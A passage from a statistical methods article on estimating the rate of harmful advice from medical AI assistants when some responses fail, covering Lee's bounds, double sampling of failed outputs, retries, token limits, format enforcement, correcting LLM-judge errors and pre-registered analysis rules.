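In a trial, however, nobody knows who belongs to which stratum. *Informed decision‐making* notes that each participant has two potential outcomes, and researchers see only the one for the treatment they received. Trialists therefore have to infer the strata from assumptions. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that some of these assumptions could not be disproved by any real experiment, and that the stratum of interest may contain few people or none.

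Paired requests remove much of this difficulty, because evaluators can send one prompt to both assistants and count the strata directly. Two problems remain.

A language model can fail on one attempt at a prompt and succeed on the next, as GPT-5.2 did with the insulin question, so the table sorts pairs of attempts rather than prompts. Suppose system A answers a question about methotrexate safely half the time, and the other half it begins a long and dangerous dosing schedule that always hits the token limit. Only the safe responses are readable, so A looks perfect on that prompt. Testing both systems on the same prompts removes differences in prompt difficulty, but failure and harm can still be linked within a prompt.

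The other problem is that the answer describes only the 690 shared requests, which are mostly those that A, the less reliable system, could handle. A developer could reasonably use them to learn which assistant gives better advice when both work normally. But a hospital would also send its assistant the other 310 requests, and B's 11.2% suggests that many of those are dangerous.

The shared set also shrinks as the number of systems grows. If ten assistants each fail independently on a random tenth of the requests, only about 35% of the requests have a readable response from all ten. Adding one very unreliable assistant to a leaderboard could therefore change how the other nine compare.

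### Lee's bounds

Sometimes the two systems never received the same requests, for instance because a company randomly assigned each user to one of them. Evaluators then can't see which requests both systems could have handled, but they can put limits on the difference between the systems on those requests. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) shows how, using a randomised experiment on Job Corps, an American job-training programme. Only people with jobs have wages, and the training may have helped some people find work, so comparing the wages of employed people in the two groups would compare different kinds of people.

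Lee's method requires the treatment to affect whether an outcome is observed in only one direction. For the two assistants, this *monotonicity* assumption means that B would give a readable response to every request for which A does. It is a different assumption from the earlier one of the same name, which said that failed responses are at least as dangerous as readable ones. Suppose now that A and B each received a random 1,000 requests. The calculation has four steps:

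1. Find the readable share for each system, 70% for A and 95% for B.
2. Under the assumption, all 700 of A's readable responses belong to requests that both systems can handle. About 700 of B's 950 do as well, and the other 250 belong to requests that only B can handle.
3. Nobody knows which 250 those are, so remove them in the two most extreme ways. Removing all 57 unsafe responses and 193 safe ones leaves B with an unsafe rate of 0%. Removing 250 safe ones leaves 57 out of 700, or 8.1%.
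4. Subtract both results from A's rate of 5.0%. The difference lies between −3.1 and +5.0 points, before sampling error.

For systems A and B, this range is about 8 points wide, compared with 35 for the worst-case bounds, but it still includes zero. Lee's own bounds were informative enough to suggest that Job Corps raised wages, and he recommends the method in his 2005 working paper for other studies in which outcomes are missing for non-random reasons.

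Pairing would have been better because it would have given a count instead of a range for B on the shared requests, and it would have tested the monotonicity assumption. That assumption is slightly wrong even in the paired table, where ten requests got a readable response only from A.

The assumption is most plausible for two versions of one assistant that differ only in their token limit, because an answer that fits within 1,000 tokens also fits within 2,000. Unrelated models tend to fail on different things, as Llama-3 70B and EuroLLM 1.7B did in tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, so the assumption is hard to defend for them.

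The estimate is more precise largely because it covers fewer requests. Ghanem and colleagues point out that Lee's bounds apply only to people whose outcomes would be observed under either treatment, so they do not give the average effect for everyone in the study. For systems A and B, the 8-point range covers only the 70% of requests that both can handle. The hospital would still know nothing about how dangerous A is on the remaining 30%.

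## Reading, retrying and preventing failed responses

Bounds and sensitivity analyses treat the content of failed responses as unknown, but 200 of system A's 300 failures contain unread text, some of which clinicians could read. Evaluators can also reduce failures by repairing the parser, retrying requests or changing the assistant's settings, though some of these fixes change what the evaluation measures.

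### Reading a random sample of the failures

When many people ignore a survey, researchers can follow up a random sample of those who didn't reply. Statisticians call this *double sampling*. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) credits it to Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, who published it in 1946. In their version, researchers post questionnaires, list everyone who misses the deadline, and interview a random subset of that list (Singh, Kumar and Manoj K., 2009, *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator*). Survey organisations still do this to save money. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey that limited telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

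A small follow-up can provide information that a large first sample lacks. The mail survey in *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* had about 53,000 respondents, but response rates of only 27% and 39% in the two states it covered. The researchers then randomly sampled 1,300 people who hadn't replied, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from more than 90% of them.

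For system A, the method has four steps:

1. List all 300 failures and let a random number generator choose 60.
2. Have clinicians read the raw text of those 60, using the same definition of serious harm as for the readable responses. Suppose they find that 12 are unsafe.
3. Estimate the hidden rate θ₀ as 12/60, or 20%.
4. Put it into the equation for p: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 9.5%.

The estimate requires no assumption about why responses failed, because every failure was equally likely to be selected. For the same assistant, deleting failed responses gave an estimate of 5%, and weighting gave 6.0%.

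With m for the number of failures read and F for the number of failures, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(p) = p(1 − p)/N + f² × θ₀(1 − θ₀)/m × (1 − m/F)

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary sampling error of N requests, which would remain even if clinicians read every failure. The rest is the extra error from reading only m of them. For system A, the two parts are 0.86 and 1.92 squared percentage points, so the standard error is √2.78, or about 1.7 points. If the hidden rate stays at 20%, more reading has this effect:

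| Failures read | Standard error | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 points | 4.1% to 14.9% |
| 60 | 1.7 points | 6.2% to 12.8% |
| 100 | 1.3 points | 6.9% to 12.1% |
| 150 | 1.2 points | 7.2% to 11.8% |
| All 300 | 0.9 points | 7.7% to 11.3% |

Reading 60 of the failed responses replaces a worst-case range 30 points wide with an interval less than 7 points wide. Reading the other 240 would narrow it by only about 3 more points. None of these intervals settles whether system A meets the hospital's 10% limit, because the estimate of 9.5% is so close to it. The remaining obstacle is ordinary sampling error, which evaluators can reduce by sending more requests. If p really is 9.5%, they would need to send about 13,000 requests and read every failed response to bring the upper end of the interval below 10%.

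The evaluators can also get a more precise estimate from the same 60 readings. About 20 of the 60 randomly chosen failures will be empty, and the evaluators already know that those contain no advice. If they choose all 60 from the 200 failures with text, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. If they read 30 answers to emergencies and 30 to routine requests, it falls to about 1.2 points, assuming that 58% of the failed emergency answers and 2% of the failed routine ones are unsafe.

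If the clinicians found nothing unsafe in 60 failures drawn from all 300, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 13 of the 300 were unsafe. System A would then have given harmful advice on at most 4.8% of these 1,000 requests.

Evaluators need to save the raw output for any of this to work. They should also save the provider's stated reason for ending each response, which was missing when Gringras tried to explain the empty outputs in *IatroBench*. The same people should label both the readable and the failed responses. If a language model labels the readable responses and clinicians label the failures, a gap between unsafe-output rates of 5% and 20% may partly reflect stricter labeling by the clinicians. Mixing some unmarked readable responses into the set the clinicians label would show how much stricter they are.

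Clinicians won't be able to label some failures either, such as a response that stops at "increase the dose to" or consists of garbled characters. Evaluators can apply worst-case bounds to these responses, following Coppock and colleagues. Suppose the clinicians label 12 of the 60 failures unsafe and 42 safe, and can't decide about 6. The hidden rate is then between 12/60 and 18/60, which puts p between 9.5% and 12.5%. The width of this range, 3 percentage points, is the failure rate multiplied by the undecided share (0.3 × 0.1). Sampling error widens the range to about 6.7% to 15.6%.

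### What each repair measures

Reading failures leaves the assistant and its responses as they were. Other remedies may produce a new response, or even test a different system.

| Remedy | What the evaluators label | When it matches the product |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient parser | The same response | A person reads the text, or the product has the same parser |
| Retry | A new response to the same request | The product retries by the same rule |
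| Retry with a stricter instruction | A response to a different request | The product adds the same instruction |
| Higher token limit | A response from a changed system | The product runs with that limit |
| Enforced format | A response from a changed system | The product enforces that format |

**Repairing the parser.** In *Hearsay or Fact*, Jhang (2026) asked language models how likely a statement was before and after they received one new piece of information. The prompt specified a format for the final lines of the response. Jhang's original parser read 77% of first attempts from Qwen3-8B and 58% from OLMo-2-7B. A revised parser, which looks for the last answer in a response, read 100% and 98.9%. In a later run with gpt-oss-120b, seven of 1,400 records became readable only after the software replaced unusual space characters with ordinary ones.

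Jhang revised the parser after studying the types of format error in a trial run, without looking at the probabilities. This made it hard to bias the parser, even unintentionally, towards a preferred result. Evaluators of a medical assistant could likewise fix their parser using a trial run with the safety labels hidden.

A lenient parser can also misread a response. One that searches for the word "unsafe" would misclassify the verdict "I would not call this unsafe", and the mistake wouldn't appear in the failure count. Evaluators should check a sample of the newly parsed labels against the text. Lenient parsing is also misleading if the product parses responses more strictly than the evaluators do.

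**Retrying.** Resending a request is usually harmless if the provider's server was overloaded and returned nothing, because the assistant never answered. Jamil and Schmitt retried only after technical faults like this. Retrying after a malformed or cut-off answer, however, discards something the assistant wrote.

Suppose evaluators take the 200 requests for which system A's failed responses contained text, and resend each one until they get a readable answer. If the new answers are unsafe as often as other readable answers to the same type of request, about 25 will be unsafe. Adding the original 35 unsafe answers gives 60 out of 1,000, or 6.0%. Clinicians reading the original texts would have arrived at 9.5%. The retries give every request a label, but they underrepresent answers that are both dangerous and prone to failure. The 6.0% is right for a product that retries until it gets a readable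 answer, but too low for one that shows users its first attempt.

**Raising the token limit.** The best evidence here on how often a token limit can cause failures comes from outside medicine. In *TeXFix-Bench*, Venkateshmurthy (2026) asked seven language models to correct errors in documents' source code so that it would compile into a finished document. The models had to write out the whole document, so long documents tended to exceed the 4,096-token limit, which happened in 2,258 of 48,651 attempts.

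Venkateshmurthy reran 1,947 of these cases with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and 1,504 (77%) compiled. Most of the cut-off responses had therefore failed because the test's original token limit was too low. At the higher limit, however, 49 of GLM-5.2's cut-off responses came back empty.

The rerun also provides rare evidence about the hidden rate. The table compares responses that fitted within the original limit with usable responses from the rerun. The original responses come from a slightly smaller set of tasks.

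| Model | Compiled, original limit | Compiled, cut-off cases after rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 93.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.8% | 79.2% |

All four models did worse on the cut-off cases, though only DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse. The cut-off tasks were probably somewhat harder, so leaving them out would have made the models look slightly better than they were. These figures can't show whether cut-off medical answers are also more dangerous.

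Rerunning only the cut-off cases can bias the estimate. Venkateshmurthy set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero, so the models should have largely repeated their first attempt and then continued it. At a higher temperature, a rerun may produce a quite different response. In the earlier methotrexate example, half of system A's answers are safe and the other half are dangerous ones that hit the limit, so with enough room, 50 out of 100 answers would be dangerous. If the evaluators rerun only the 50 cut-off cases, about 25 of the new answers will be short and safe, and the measured rate will be about 25%. To avoid this, they can rerun all 100 requests or have the assistant continue each cut-off answer from where it stopped.

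**Enforcing a format.** Some interfaces can make the assistant follow a fixed format by blocking, at each step, any token that would break it. This prevents most malformed output, although a response can still be cut off at the token limit. Enforcing a format might also change the advice. For example, a form with a required dose field could lead an assistant to name a dose when it would otherwise have asked about the patient's kidney function.

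Two studies outside medicine changed the format their prompts asked for, without enforcing it, and the effects varied. Jhang asked for either one probability or five weighted estimates, which the software averaged. With five estimates, the share of OLMo-2's answers near 0% or 100% dropped from 42.0% to 4.9%, and the average shift in its answers after new information fell from 20.0 to 6.3 points. For gpt-6.1-sol, the average shift fell only from 25.3 to 22.8 points. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend*, had models choose a hotel and give a reason in JSON. Asking for the reason before the choice changed the estimated influence of each hotel feature by at most 0.8 percentage points.

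These results can't predict how enforcing a format would affect medical advice. Evaluators can find out for their own assistant by sending the same requests with and without the format enforced and having clinicians label both sets of answers. If the product will enforce the format, they should test it that way and treat any change in the advice as part of the product.

### When the judge is wrong

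A judge can also return a readable verdict that is wrong. Evaluators need different methods for these incorrect labels than for failed responses, which have no label.

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe responses that it passes. If q is the share of readable responses that the judge flags, then

q = sensitivity × θ₁ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ₁)

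and solving for the true rate gives

θ₁ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a language model judge had labelled system A's 700 responses with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and had flagged 5% of them as unsafe. The corrected rate, θ₁, is 0.03/0.88, or 3.4%, which is about 24 unsafe responses rather than the 35 flagged. Of those flags, 13 or 14 would be false alarms, and the judge would have missed two or three unsafe responses. This correction gives no information about θ₀. If clinicians labelled the sample of failures themselves, θ₀ is still 20%, and p becomes 0.7 × 0.034 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 8.4%.

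The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor, because the denominator in the formula above, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is then close to zero. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge whether answers agreed with a reference. On one half of the benchmark, under one of three prompts, the denominator ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. Dividing by 0.09 makes any sampling error in q about eleven times as large.

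Asking the same judge again can add little information. Zhang and Martinez collected ten verdicts on each answer and found that, on that half of the benchmark, the ten contained only as much information as one or two independent verdicts. A second call may recover an unreadable verdict, but a majority vote will do little to correct a mistake the judge keeps making.

Evaluators also have to estimate the judge's error rates, usually from a small set of responses that people have labelled. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that allows for this uncertainty. For a limit α on the true unsafe rate, it has three steps:

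1. Use the human labels to estimate the true positive rate TPR (the sensitivity) and the false positive rate FPR (1 − specificity).
2. Convert the limit into the share of responses the judge would flag at that rate: α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.
3. Subtract a margin for sampling error in the judge's verdicts and in both estimated error rates. The assistant passes if the judge flags less than the result.

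For a 5% risk of wrongly passing an unsafe assistant, the margin is 1.645 times the square root of

α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀

where n is the number of responses the judge labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe responses in the human-labelled set. Suppose clinicians have labelled a separate set of 420 responses, 20 unsafe and 400 safe, and the judge flagged 18 of the unsafe ones and 8 of the safe ones. The hospital's 10% limit then becomes 10.8% on the judge's scale, and subtracting the margin lowers it to 8.3%. The judge flagged 5% of system A's readable responses, so they pass.

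That result covers only the 700 responses with a verdict. The method could not certify system A as a whole without labels for the failures, and a judge calibrated on complete answers may make different mistakes on broken ones. Feng and colleagues also show that their test beats human labels alone only if the judge is good enough.

### Rules to fix before the run

Every remedy involves a choice that could change the result, so evaluators should make these choices before they see any safety labels. Jhang wrote an analysis plan before the main run and published it with a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The plan allowed one retry with the same prompt after an unreadable or cut-off answer. If the retry failed too, Jhang counted the answer as missing and assigned it the value least favourable to the conclusion. In the original three-model test, only 3 of 6,600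 answers were missing, all from OLMo-2, and the conclusions about OLMo-2 held under these worst-case values.

Baig and colleagues allowed two retries, each with a stricter reminder about the format. They planned to test whether failures depended on the hotels, the prompt or the model, and to report worst-case bounds if any model failed on more than 5% of its calls. They recorded 15 failures in 61,459 calls, too few for the planned test, and treated these failures as ignorable.

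All 15 failures came from one small model, phi3:mini, on a task that asked for a ranked top three. It failed on 5.1% of those calls but on only 0.26% of its calls overall, so whether it crossed the threshold depended on which calls were counted. This hardly mattered for the hotel study, because its main estimates came from other tasks. But a safety evaluation should specify whether its threshold also applies to small groups of high-risk cases, such as emergencies. The 15 exclude responses that failed at first but succeeded on a retry. Users of a product without retries would see those failures, so evaluators should also report the failure rate on the first attempt, as Jhang does.

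A 5% threshold would also be too lenient for rare harms. If 0.5% of readable responses are unsafe and 4.9% of all responses fail, the evaluators would not have to report bounds, yet the true unsafe rate could be as high as 5.4%. It is better to set the threshold at the largest failure rate at which the assistant could still pass if every failed response were unsafe.

For system A, a plan might contain these rules:

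1. **Kinds of failure.** Count provider errors, empty responses, cut-off responses, malformed responses and unreadable verdicts separately. Save the raw text and the provider's reason for stopping.
2. **Retry limit.** Resend a request once if the provider returned an error instead of a response. Don't resend it after any other failure unless the product would.
3. **Estimand.** Estimate harmful advice per request, judged on the text the user receives.
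4. **Primary rule.** Count empty responses as containing no advice. Have clinicians read 30 failed emergency answers and 30 failed routine ones, chosen at random, and weight the results by the number of failures in each group.
5. **Range of δ.** Report worst-case bounds for any text the clinicians can't label. If they can't read a sample at all, calculate p for values of δ from 0.5 to 15, and publish the tipping point.
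6. **Pilot.** Repair the parser and choose the settings on separate requests. If a setting has to change after the main run begins, send all the requests again.

The upper limit of 15 in the fifth rule is roughly the odds ratio between emergencies and routine requests, which a team could estimate from its pilot.

The results should include the number of failures of each kind and the rates among all requests and among readable responses. *TeXFix-Bench* shows how far apart these two rates can be. Of the seven models, Qwen3.7 Max had the highest success rate among usable responses (94.4%) but the lowest among all attempts (56.7%). Grok 4.3 scored 84.2% on both measures because all its responses were usable.
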